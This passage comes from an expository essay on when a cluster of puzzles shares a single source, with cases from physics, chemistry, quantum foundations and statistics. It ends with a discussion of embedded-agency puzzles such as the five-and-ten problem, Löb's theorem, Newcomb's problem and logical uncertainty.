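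An anomaly may need neither extra matter nor a new law. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) mentions one in the Moon's orbit that came from the tides the Moon raises on the Earth. For galaxies, most researchers favour dark matter, and they have a better reason than the precedent of Neptune. According to *Dark Matter* (2024), they favour it because nobody has found a convincing change to gravity that reproduces all the anomalies, although some proposals fit a few of them.

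### Phlogiston

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that metals and fuels contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes when they burn. In this theory, a metal that loses its phlogiston turns into a dull powder, its calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which was thought to be rich in phlogiston, turns it back into metal. The theory also explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, since it held that all metals contain phlogiston and the ores lack it.

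Norton traces the failure to the false assumption that compounds inherit the properties of their ingredients. If they did, the shine that metals share would be good evidence for a shared ingredient. But table salt is made of sodium, a metal that explodes in water, and chlorine, a poisonous gas, and it resembles neither. Carbon and chlorine can form a cleaning solvent or, with oxygen, a gas used in chemical warfare.

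The strongest objection to phlogiston at the time was that metals gain weight when they turn into calx, although they have supposedly lost phlogiston. A hundred grams of tin gains about 27 grams when it turns completely into calx. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain in the 1770s and 1780s by showing that metals take up a gas, which he named oxygen, from the air.

Burning and the formation of a calx do have a common cause, but the phlogiston chemists had the exchange backwards, since something enters the metal instead of leaving it. The resemblance among metals has a separate cause, mainly electrons that move freely through the metal, which physicists understood only in the twentieth century. Lavoisier's insight therefore explained only part of the cluster, and the rest had no explanation for over a hundred years. He also kept heat on his list of chemical elements as caloric, a substance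 that hot bodies supposedly contained.

The search for a single cause of the spread of the Indo-European languages may also fail. In 2023 Paul Heggarty and colleagues combined a study of vocabulary with evidence from ancient DNA and concluded that the languages spread in more than one stage. If so, farming and horse riding may each explain part of the spread.

### Supersymmetry

Since the 1970s physicists have hoped that one idea, supersymmetry, would fill several gaps in particle physics. It gives every known kind of particle a heavier partner, with a spin that differs by half a unit. The partners would serve three purposes:

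- The hierarchy problem is that the Higgs boson is about 10¹⁷ times lighter than the energy at which gravity becomes strong, although quantum effects should drag its mass up towards that energy. The partners' effects have the opposite sign and cancel the pull, as long as the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson.
- In many versions of the theory the lightest partner cannot decay, so a large amount should be left over from the early universe. If it has a suitable mass and interacts only weakly with ordinary matter, it could be the dark matter.
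- The strengths of three of the fundamental forces change with energy and come close to meeting at very high energies, but with the known particles alone they miss. With partners at around 1,000 GeV, a unit in which the Higgs boson has a mass of 125, they meet almost exactly.

The meeting of the forces was impressive evidence. Two lines on a graph usually cross somewhere, but a third need not pass through the same point. Strikingly, the partners also had to have roughly the masses that the hierarchy problem required. Many physicists therefore expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find them soon after it started.

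The Large Hadron Collider's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, found no convincing sign of the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry in data collected from 2015 to 2018. In the simplest scenarios, the searches ruled out partners of the gluon, which carries the strong force, with masses up to about 2,300 GeV, and partners of the top quark up to about 1,300 GeV. The limits are much weaker for partners that aren't affected by the strong force, and some of these could still be as light as 200 GeV. Underground detectors have not found the dark matter particle either.

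Defenders point out that the limits depend on how the partners decay. For example, a partner that decays into another of nearly equal mass leaves little to detect. Howard Baer and colleagues argue that only the partners of the Higgs boson have to be light, and that the others can weigh several thousand GeV without bringing back the hierarchy problem. In 2004 Nima Arkani-Hamed and Savas Dimopoulos had already proposed "split" supersymmetry, which leaves the hierarchy problem unsolved but keeps the dark matter particle and the unification of the forces. Some critics, such as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, doubt that the hierarchy problem needs solving, because a very small number is not a contradiction.

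These replies are legitimate, but supersymmetry looked so good because one range of masses would serve all three purposes. Each version that moves the partners beyond the collider's reach, or drops one of the purposes, loses part of that support. Supersymmetry may still be true, but the three benefits together were a poor guide to what the collider would find.

### A toy theory of limited knowledge

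Physicists use a mathematical object called the quantum state to predict the results of measurements, but they disagree about what it describes, much as philosophers disagree about the Liar. It could describe reality, like the position and speed of a ball, or somebody's incomplete knowledge, like the odds on where the ball might be. The knowledge view is attractive because a quantum state seems to change abruptly when someone makes a measurement. This would be mysterious if the state were a physical thing, but it is ordinary for someone's knowledge to change when they learn a result.

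Spekkens (2007) argued for this view in *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* by inventing a toy theory. Its single main principle is that someone who knows as much as possible about a system still lacks exactly as much knowledge about it as they have. Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2021), in *A consolidating review of Spekkens' toy theory*, describe the theory as a classical one with the uncertainty principle added.

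The simplest system has four possible real states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two yes-or-no questions can identify the real state, so by the principle a person can know the answer to only one. A person can therefore narrow the state to two possibilities at most, such as "1 or 2" or "1 or 3". The six possible pairs correspond to six standard states of a quantum bit.

Several quantum puzzles now have simple explanations:

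1. Some pairs of quantum states are impossible to tell apart with certainty. In the toy theory, a system that somebody prepared as "1 or 2" and one prepared as "1 or 3" may both really be in state 1, and then no test can tell them apart.
2. Measurement disturbs a quantum system. Suppose you know that the state is "1 or 2", and a measurement gives "1 or 3". You would then know that it was 1, which is too much. So the measurement must sometimes swap 1 and 3, and afterwards you know only "1 or 3".
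3. No machine can copy an unknown quantum state. In the toy theory, put a blank system in "1 or 2" beside the system to be copied. Each preparation then allows four combinations of real states, and "1 or 2" and "1 or 3" have two of these in common. After perfect copying they would have only one in common, with both systems in state 1. But the theory's reversible processes only rearrange the real states, so they can't change how many the preparations share.

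The toy theory also reproduces teleportation. In quantum theory, Alice can transfer an unknown state to Bob by sending him only two bits, if they already share a suitable pair of particles. In the toy theory, they share two systems and know that both are in the same real state, but not which state it is. Alice measures how the system she wants to transfer is related to her half of the pair. This measurement has four possible results, so two bits are enough to tell Bob how to rearrange the states of his own system. The description that fitted Alice's system then fits Bob's.

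Spekkens lists many more parallels and takes their variety and quality as evidence that quantum states are states of knowledge. His principle is short and rigid, so it could easily have failed to reproduce so much, and its success is more impressive than a flexible theory's would be. But he designed the theory with quantum phenomena in mind, and he admits that his measure of knowledge is unconventional. The parallels also show only that limited knowledge could produce such phenomena, and something else may produce them in nature.

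### What the toy theory leaves out

The toy theory is local, meaning that acting on one system never affects the real state of a distant one. It is also noncontextual, meaning roughly that the result of a measurement does not depend on which other measurements accompany it. Theorems by John Bell and by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker show that no such theory can match all the predictions of quantum theory.

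The difference appears even with just two quantum bits in one of the four standard states of maximum correlation. For each of the three standard measurements, applying it to both bits gives results that either always agree or always disagree. The number of measurements that give disagreement is always odd in quantum theory but always even in the toy theory.

The toy theory also has only a few states of knowledge, while quantum theory has a continuous range. Ordinary computers can simulate the toy theory efficiently, so it cannot explain why quantum computers might be much faster. Spekkens thought these gaps were the best clues to what was missing. He found it "intriguing to speculate" that physicists lack "just one additional conceptual ingredient" from which all the rest might follow. But he could not say what the knowledge is about, which he called the central obstacle.

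### A theorem against the knowledge view

Four years later a theorem made the obstacle much larger. Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph (2011), in *On the reality of the quantum state*, considered two ways of preparing a quantum bit, which give states that no measurement can reliably tell apart. On the knowledge view, as in the toy theory, the same real state can sometimes result from either preparation. Call such a real state ambiguous. The argument then runs as follows:

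1. Suppose that each preparation gives an ambiguous real state with probability at least q.
2. Prepare two systems independently. There are four possible combinations of preparations, and with probability at least q² both systems end up in ambiguous states.
3. In those cases nothing in the systems reveals which of the four combinations someone used.
4. Quantum theory allows a joint measurement with four outcomes, each of which is impossible for a different one of the four combinations.
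5. When both systems are ambiguous, the measuring device must still give some outcome, and whichever it gives could be the impossible one. So impossible outcomes would sometimes occur.
6. Quantum theory predicts that they never do, so q must be zero.

If q were 0.1, this problem would arise in at least 1 per cent of runs. The toy theory avoids the contradiction only because it has no equivalent of that joint measurement. With more systems, the argument extends to any two different quantum states. It also allows for experimental error. If the outcome probabilities matched the quantum predictions to within 1 in 10,000, the two preparations could overlap by at most about 2 per cent.

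The theorem's two main assumptions are that an isolated system has a real physical state and that systems prepared independently have independent real states. Pusey and colleagues accept that a knowledge view can survive if one of these is given up. Some physicists already reject the first, holding that a quantum state represents information about future measurement results and not about an underlying reality. Others could reject the second, though Pusey and colleagues call the known models that do so "extremely contrived". They also point out that their own conclusion is awkward, because if the quantum state is physical, then either its sudden change during measurement is a physical process that nobody has properly defined, or every possible result has a counterpart in reality.

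Leifer (2014), in *Is the Quantum State Real?*, reviews the criticisms of these assumptions and finds the assumptions more convincing than those of two rival theorems. Myrvold (2019), in *On the Status of Quantum State Realism*, proved a version that replaces the independence assumption with a weaker one. He thinks the attempt to do without physical quantum states was worth making, but that no evidence supports its conclusion. That verdict is harsh given the toy theory's many parallels, but it is fair to ask for more than parallels because the toy theory disagrees with experiment.

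The theorem doesn't rule out a more modest claim, that many supposedly quantum puzzles don't depend on what is special about quantum theory. Richard Feynman thought that interference, in which single particles build up a pattern of stripes as overlapping waves do, contained the heart of the subject. Spekkens and three colleagues built a larger toy theory that reproduces the features of interference people usually find puzzling. When Jonte Hance and Hossenfelder disputed this, Catani, Leifer and colleagues (2022) defended it in *Reply to "Comment on 'Why interference phenomena do not capture the essence'"*. *Noncontextual versus contextual interferometry* (2026) finds that such models can reproduce some interference experiments with single particles but not others. Limited knowledge can therefore explain only part of a phenomenon that had looked like one puzzle.

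## What can a shared theme show before anyone has the answer?

Supersymmetry and Spekkens's toy theory were definite proposals that people could test. Often researchers have only a list of puzzles and a feature that the puzzles share. The odds form of Bayes's rule still applies, with this likelihood ratio:

P(theme | one source) / P(theme | separate sources).

Puzzles that come from one fault often resemble one another, so the top number is usually fairly high and the bottom number matters most.

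### How biologists weigh a resemblance

Biologists have a similar problem when they ask whether a trait shared by two species is evidence of a common ancestor. Whales and fish have similar bodies because both have to swim, and Darwin called such adaptations "almost valueless" as evidence of ancestry. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, worked out when he was right.

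Let p be the probability that a species has the trait. If two species have separate ancestors, the probability that both have it is p × p. If they have a common ancestor, it is p × c, where c is the probability that one species has the trait given that the other does. The likelihood ratio for a common ancestor is therefore

(p × c) / (p × p) = c/p.

Since c is at most 1, the ratio is at most 1/p. It comes close to 1/p if the ancestor lived so recently that its descendants have hardly changed. The ratio is at most 2 for a trait that half of all species have, but it can be almost 100 for a trait that one species in a hundred has. With a more distant ancestor, c falls towards p and the ratio towards 1.

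For puzzles, p is the probability that a puzzle with a separate source would have the theme. A theme that is important in every puzzle is still weak evidence of a shared source if most puzzles would have it anyway. But an important shared feature can also be strong evidence. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, which is useful to them, and Sober and Steel think it is strong evidence of common ancestry, arguably because natural selection has kept it from changing.

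They also construct a case in which a resemblance is evidence for separate ancestors. Similarly, two bowls of the same potato salad at a party are more likely if two guests brought them without consulting each other than if one person did all the cooking. A single fault can also produce puzzles that look quite different. For example, physicists went wrong about both the glow of a furnace and the heat capacity of nitrogen by assuming equipartition.

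### How the puzzles got onto the list

The ratio can grow quickly with more puzzles. Suppose that 60 per cent of puzzles with separate sources would have a given theme, and that puzzles with one source either all have it or all lack it. If ten puzzles all have it, the ratio is 0.6/0.6¹⁰, or about 99, so even a fairly common theme would be strong evidence of a single source.

However, this calculation assumes that nobody considered the theme when choosing the puzzles. If someone chose them because they fitted the theme, they were certain to fit it whatever their sources, so the ratio is exactly 1. Many real lists fall in between. Researchers interested in a theme tend to notice puzzles that have it, so perhaps 95 per cent of the puzzles they would list have it anyway. If all ten puzzles on such a list have the theme, the ratio is only about 1.6. Near-duplicates also count for less, since two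 versions of one puzzle will share its themes.

Take the landowners quarrelling over boundaries along a river. If someone recorded quarrels only at riverside farms, their shared location would mean nothing. But suppose a county court heard twelve boundary disputes in a year, all beside the river, although only a tenth of the county's boundaries are there. It would be hard to believe that the river had nothing to do with them.

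Public health officials often face this problem when people notice that many of their neighbours have cancer and suspect a common cause, such as polluted water. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations since 1990, covering 567 cancers or groups of cancers. Investigators confirmed an increase in 72 of the 567. They linked three of those to a suspected exposure, with varying confidence, and found a clear cause in only one investigation.

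Some neighbourhoods will have many cases by chance, and drawing a boundary around the cases after noticing them makes the number look more surprising than it was. Still, the lack of a known cause doesn't prove there was none, because most clusters are small and records of exposure are poor. Goodman and colleagues note that studies have been more informative when the patients shared an occupation or an unusual risk. Examples include mesothelioma among people who worked with asbestos, and a rare vaginal cancer among women whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy.

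A theme can also be too general. Most unsolved problems in philosophy involve a concept that nobody has defined well, so it is no surprise if ten of them share this feature. A useful check is to look for the theme outside the cluster. Self-reference, for instance, also occurs in sentences that produce no paradox.

Choosing the theme after seeing the puzzles weakens the evidence further. Suppose a researcher would find any of twenty themes striking, and each has an independent 1 in 50 chance of fitting a particular set of unrelated puzzles. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Even if puzzles with one source were certain to share such a theme, finding one would give a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 50 for a theme named in advance. People rarely keep count of the descriptions they tried and dropped, so a safer test is to write the theme down and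 see whether the next puzzle fits.

### What makes the evidence stronger

A shared theme counts for more if people found the puzzles independently. In the 1930s, Fritz Zwicky found that the galaxies in the Coma cluster move so fast that the cluster must contain far more matter than anyone can see. By the early 1970s, astronomers had found that gas and stars far from the centres of single galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. As Duerr and Wolf recount, most astronomers studied these two problems separately until 1974. That year, two papers connected them with a third problem, a shortage of matter in the universe as a whole. All three problems suggested roughly the same amount of missing matter.

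Nobody had chosen the first two problems to fit a theory of dark matter, so their agreement was good evidence that they were connected. The third was weaker evidence. Many cosmologists thought matter was missing because they preferred a model with just enough matter to close the universe, a preference that had little to do with observation. Dark matter now appears to make up about 27 per cent of the universe's energy, far less than that model required.

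Matching numbers can be evidence of a common source because unrelated numbers can differ in so many ways. Suppose two unrelated estimates could each fall anywhere in a thousandfold range, and were as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or in any other doubling. They would agree to within a factor of two about 19 per cent of the time, and to within 10 per cent about 3 per cent of the time. If a common source guaranteed agreement, the first match would be about 5 times as likely with a common source as without one, and the second about 36 times as likely.

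Paradoxes usually have no numbers to compare, so the nearest equivalent is to find the same doubtful premise in each argument. The paradoxes of Russell, Cantor and Burali-Forti, for example, all rely on naive comprehension. A shared premise is much better evidence than a similar subject matter.

If a partial solution to one puzzle also works on another, that is further evidence that the puzzles have a common source. Suppose this would happen half the time if they had one source, and one time in twenty if they did not. A success then multiplies the odds of a common source by 10, and a failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so a failure is weaker evidence against a common source than a success is for one. The numbered truth words that Quine described work for Grelling's antinomy, the Liar and Berry's puzzle, but not for Russell's antinomy.

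However, the solution must be fairly specific. Algebra helps with thousands of unrelated problems, so its success with two puzzles is little reason to think they have one source.

### Puzzles that people recognise only afterwards

Counting how often a single idea resolved a whole cluster in the past may not give reliable prior odds, because the clusters in history books may not be the ones that people saw at the time. Lightman and Gingerich's *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992) argues that scientists recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. Before that, they ignore the odd fact or accept it as given. The paper calls this late recognition "retrorecognition".

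Lightman and Gingerich's clearest example is that Ptolemy had to tie the motions of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn to the Sun. Peurbach had noticed the Sun's role, but they say nobody remarked that Ptolemy's assumption was odd until Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus. Gemma complained that Ptolemy simply assumed the tie, whereas it followed necessarily from the Copernican system.

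In another example, the mass that makes an object hard to push equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why gold and wood fall equally fast. Newton checked this with pendulums containing gold, silver, wood, wheat and other materials, and later experiments confirmed it to within a few parts in a billion. Newton's theory didn't explain why the two were equal, and most physicists accepted it as a fact until Einstein built general relativity around it.

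Lightman and Gingerich admit that retrorecognition is hard to document, because people rarely record facts that don't strike them as strange. They also report that the equality of the two masses puzzled Newton. Their thesis is therefore more convincing as a claim about how seriously scientists took these facts than as a claim that nobody had noticed a problem.

A new theory can have this effect even if it is never confirmed. In 1969 the physicist Robert Dicke pointed out that the early universe's expansion and gravity must have balanced to about one part in 10⁵⁹ to be as close as they are today. Few cosmologists thought this needed explaining until 1981, when Alan Guth proposed inflation, a brief burst of extremely rapid expansion that would produce the balance. Charles Misner said he hadn't taken the problem seriously until then, but he and many others came to regard the balance as important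 whether or not inflation turned out to be true.

Lists of historical successes are misleading because they include puzzles that people connected only after finding the answer. A textbook may present a dozen puzzles that one theory solved, when people still looking for the answer would have listed only three or four. The cluster looks larger and more obviously unified than it did to them. Berkson's paradox, for example, was grouped with Simpson's and Lord's after causal diagrams connected them. A list of today's puzzles may likewise leave out the facts that would reveal their source.

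A puzzle in a cluster can also turn out not to be real. In the 1960s astronomers thought they had found too many quasars at one distance, and some explained this by adding a cosmological constant, a term that can make the universe's expansion speed up. Within a few years the excess turned out to be spurious. Duerr and Wolf describe how the constant returned in the 1990s on better evidence, including observations of exploding stars. Losing one puzzle doesn't refute the unifying idea, but anyone counting puzzles should check that each is real.

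### Remembered successes and Kuhn's crises

People also remember successful ideas better than failed ones. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller made the same point about predictions: "Forgetting many failed predictions makes success seem more surprising." Suppose people proposed a single idea to resolve each of 100 clusters, and 20 of those ideas worked. If historians remembered 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, they would remember 18 successes and 8 failures. They would conclude that such ideas work about 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

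Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), find a similar problem in the debate over whether successful scientific theories are approximately true. One side argues that their success would otherwise be a miracle, and the other that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. They argue that both sides commit the base-rate fallacy. To judge how strongly a theory's success supports its truth, we need to know how common true theories are to begin with, and neither argument establishes this.

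Thomas Kuhn (1996), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, first published in 1962, held that discovery begins when scientists become aware of an anomaly, and that accumulating anomalies can lead to a crisis and then to a new theory. On this view, a growing list of failures is a reason to suspect the existing concepts, but it doesn't follow that one new concept will replace them. Kelvin's two clouds, for example, required two separate theories.

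### The historical cases side by side

The following table compares the cases from earlier sections. "Exact" means the puzzles shared a specific premise or quantitative pattern, and "loose" means they only resembled one another or posed problems for the same theory.

| Cluster | Did people notice the theme beforehand? | How precise was it? | Ideas needed | What was left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
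| Reversals of the planets | Yes, but few saw a problem | Exact | One | Whether the Earth moves |
| Five paradoxes of statistics | For two of the five | Loose | One set of rules | Some reversals, and how to choose a diagram |
| Russell's seven contradictions | Yes | Loose | At least two | The Liar and other paradoxes about language |
| The three paradoxes about sets | Yes, by 1903 | Exact | One, with several candidates | Which idea of a set is right |
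| Paradoxes of heat | Partly, since some arose from the new idea | Loose | One, plus further physics | The low-entropy past and Maxwell's demon |
| Kelvin's two clouds | Yes | Loose | Two | Little |
| Specific heats and black-body light | Yes, by 1905 | Exact | One | What quantum theory means |
| Orbits of Uranus and Mercury | Yes | Loose | Two | Little |
| Burning and the likeness of metals | Yes | Loose | At least two | The likeness of metals, for over a century |
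| Three gaps in particle physics | Yes | Fairly exact | Unknown | All three |
| Quantum puzzles in the toy theory | Yes | Fairly exact | Unknown | Correlations that the toy theory gets wrong |

One idea was enough in all three cases with an exact theme, but in only one or two of the six with a loose theme, as we would expect from the likelihood ratios. However, it is easier to call a theme exact once we know the answer, and the themes in the two undecided cases also looked exact to many physicists.

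The results also depend on where we draw each cluster's boundary. The paradoxes about sets succeed as a group of three, but two of them also appear on Russell's list of seven, which failed as a whole. The specific heats of gases belong to one cluster that needed two ideas and to another that needed only one.

The sample is small and hand-picked, mostly from famous episodes in physics and logic, so it can't support an estimate that, say, 40 or 50 per cent of clusters have a single solution. To estimate that rate, someone would have to take lists of related problems that researchers drew up before the answers were known, and follow every one to its outcome.

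### Is a theme worth pursuing?

Research can be worth doing even when it is unlikely to succeed. Duerr and Wolf call a hypothesis worth pursuing if it deserves further development and testing, even if the evidence isn't yet good enough to believe it. They apply this to dark matter, where they take the long, unsuccessful search for the most likely candidate particles as a reminder that a promising idea may still fail.

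One justification for looking for a common source weighs the expected benefit against the effort required. *Rationally warranted promise* develops this approach in detail. Suppose the search would take one researcher a year and have a 5 per cent chance of producing an insight that saves fifty years of work. The expected saving is two and a half years, so the search is worth making even though it will probably fail.

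It is less clear that this reasoning extends to a theme with no hypothesis. Duerr and Wolf start from a hypothesis that would explain the facts, but a theme such as "these puzzles all involve self-reference" doesn't explain anything. It also doesn't predict a result that could prove it wrong, which matters because Duerr and Wolf count ease of testing as one reason an idea takes fewer resources to pursue.

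But experiments and research questions can be worth pursuing too, not just hypotheses. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that we can assess them by how much we would learn, how likely we are to succeed and whether the work is feasible. A shared theme can at least suggest a good question, namely whether the puzzles rely on the same doubtful assumption. Researchers can answer it with fairly little effort by writing out each puzzle as a set of clashing statements, as Lycan recommends, and comparing the sets.

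An open-ended search for one deep insight is harder to justify, because without a candidate researchers have no obvious point at which to give up. They should decide in advance what would persuade them to go back to solving the puzzles one at a time, such as several partial solutions that don't carry over to the other puzzles.

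## Which puzzles about agency belong together, and what do they share?

Two of the best-known puzzles about embedded agents depend on the same theorem. Others have little in common beyond the label, and several would also arise for an agent that was not part of its world.

### Agents outside and inside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, a paper that collects the MIRI series, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game and stands outside it, as a chess player does. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. To play well, he works out which button presses lead to the highest score.

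AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, makes this picture precise. It starts with every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). It drops the programs that conflict with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. AIXI can consider any world that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" because the agent is made of different stuff from its environment.

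Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent. She differs from Alexei in four ways:

- She has no fixed input and output channels. Her choice is one more fact about the world, and it can affect things by routes other than her hands.
- She is smaller than her world.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She is made of parts, like everything around her, and the parts can change or work against one another.

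These features inspired four groups of problems, about making decisions, modelling the world, delegating to other agents, and keeping an agent's parts aligned. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the features are not "a partition". For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much bigger than she is may contain copies of her, which would make it harder to distinguish her output from theirs.

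### The five-and-ten problem

In one puzzle, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It clearly should take the $10, but an agent with a fairly natural design takes the $5.

The agent knows its own program and the rules of its small world, where it keeps whatever money it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

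The trouble comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Inference, a science review, explains why this is surprising. If a system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so "if P is provable, then P" holds for every P. Yet the system can prove that conditional only for statements it can already prove.

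The proof is Curry's argument about Santa Claus with "provable" in place of "true". Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P", and assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation line by line. In outline, the system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, since that is what L states.
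2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, because a proof is something the system can check.
3. From steps 1 and 2, P is provable.
4. By the assumption, P is therefore true.
5. So if L is provable, then P. But that is L, so the system has now proved L.
6. Since L is provable, P follows from step 5.

Curry's argument proves any statement without an assumption, but Löb's needs the assumption in step 4, so it is a theorem and not a paradox.

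Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
4. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
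5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from its own program.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and the agent believes nothing false. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, since a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof. The argument doesn't need unlimited time either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

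The example's setup somewhat favors the $5, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. If the roles were reversed, the same reasoning would lead it to the $10. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds takes the $10 in this simple world. But if someone rewrites the world's program so that it behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof can be a spurious one.

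The problem comes from the agent's knowledge of itself. In support of this, a comment under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that one proposed fix works by leaving the agent's program out of the axioms, which restores the barrier between the agent and its world.

The problem can also arise without Löb's theorem. An agent that works with probabilities and is certain that it won't take the $10 has to divide by zero to find the expected value of taking it. If the agent leaves a little room for doubt, it can calculate a value, but it may judge the action by the strange circumstances in which it would take it. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it always turns left, whatever lies to the right.

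### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is in the same group. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

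If you take only the opaque box, it has a 99% chance of holding the million, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, that chance is 1%, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. But the contents of the box are already fixed when you choose. If the chance that the opaque box is full is now p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The first calculation uses what your choice is evidence for, while the second uses only what your choice causes. This is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, but it doesn't settle which calculation a rational person should follow, and philosophers still disagree.

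In Newcomb's problem, you don't have a single fixed output channel, because your way of deciding affects the world through both your hand and the predictor's model of you. Demski and Garrabrant describe the five-and-ten problem as cutting a piece shaped like you out of the world, and problems like Newcomb's as what happens when the world contains several such pieces. The connection is real, but the puzzles are less alike than this suggests. People dispute the right answer to Newcomb's problem, whereas everyone knows the right answer to the five-and-ten problem and the difficulty is getting a formal reasoner to reach it. The argument in Newcomb's problem also doesn't use Löb's theorem, and it still applies if you are completely unsure what you will do.

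### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence toward those that predict well. Most guarantees that this will work assume realizability, meaning the true hypothesis is in the set and has some probability from the start. AIXI can satisfy this assumption because it is bigger than any world it considers. To satisfy it, Emmy would need a model of the whole world, including a model of herself as large as she is.

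Some guarantees hold without realizability. If an agent initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/1,024, its predictions will never be more than 10 bits worse in total than that hypothesis's own, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. When heads are ten ahead, the agent favours the first hypothesis by about 59,000 to 1. Heads and tails will each get ten ahead again and again, so the agent will for ever swing between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

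The agent has this problem because it is smaller than the world, so it can't simply add the missing hypotheses. But statisticians have the same problem when they study something they are not part of and leave the truth out of their models.

Being inside the world causes a different problem, which extra memory would not solve. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map can then be accurate, however large the paper, for much the same reason that the Liar sentence has no stable truth value. Game theorists avoid this kind of problem in rock-paper-scissors by having each player choose at random.

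### Uncertainty about logic

An agent smaller than its world could still know the exact laws of physics and how everything began, but it would be unable to work out most of what followed. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so a perfect Bayesian must already give a probability of either 0 or 1 that it is 7, while most people would say one in ten.

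An obvious remedy is to start with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and update them whenever somebody finds a proof. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how this can go wrong for any reasoner whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and for any statement about which it is unsure.

1. No program can sort mathematical statements so that all the provable ones fall on one side and all the refutable ones on the other.
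2. So the reasoner cannot give every provable statement a probability above one half, assuming A, and every refutable one a probability of one half or less. Otherwise its probabilities would do the sorting.
3. There must therefore be a theorem T that it thinks no more than 50 per cent likely if A is true. (If the failure is with a refutable statement, T is that statement's negation.)
4. Show it a proof of "if A, then T", which is a theorem because T is.
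5. This rules out the cases in which A is true and T is false, which made up at least half the probability of A. The odds of A fall by at least half.

Ten such proofs lower the probability of A from 1/2 to less than 1 in 1,000, and similar proofs using "not A" raise it again. A "troll" can keep doing this while A remains undecided, without stating anything false. In the essay's example of a similar effect, people may lose confidence in the axiom of choice when they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Researchers later found a way to construct a reasoner that resists trolling.

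Embeddedness may not cause any of this. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* lists missed implications among the problems of embedded agents, but a reader objected in a comment that the cause is being finite rather than being in the world. That seems right, because Alexei would have the same trouble with a game too complicated for him to work out, even though he sits outside it.

### Trusting a successor

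Agents often need help from others, including their own future selves. The third group of problems is about how an agent can trust a helper whose decisions it cannot predict in detail. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simple case adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine may perform a certain action only after establishing that a statement A is true. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A.

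1. The machine knows that the assistant reasons in its own system, so it knows that A is provable in that system.
2. To act, it needs A itself, and not merely the fact that A is provable.
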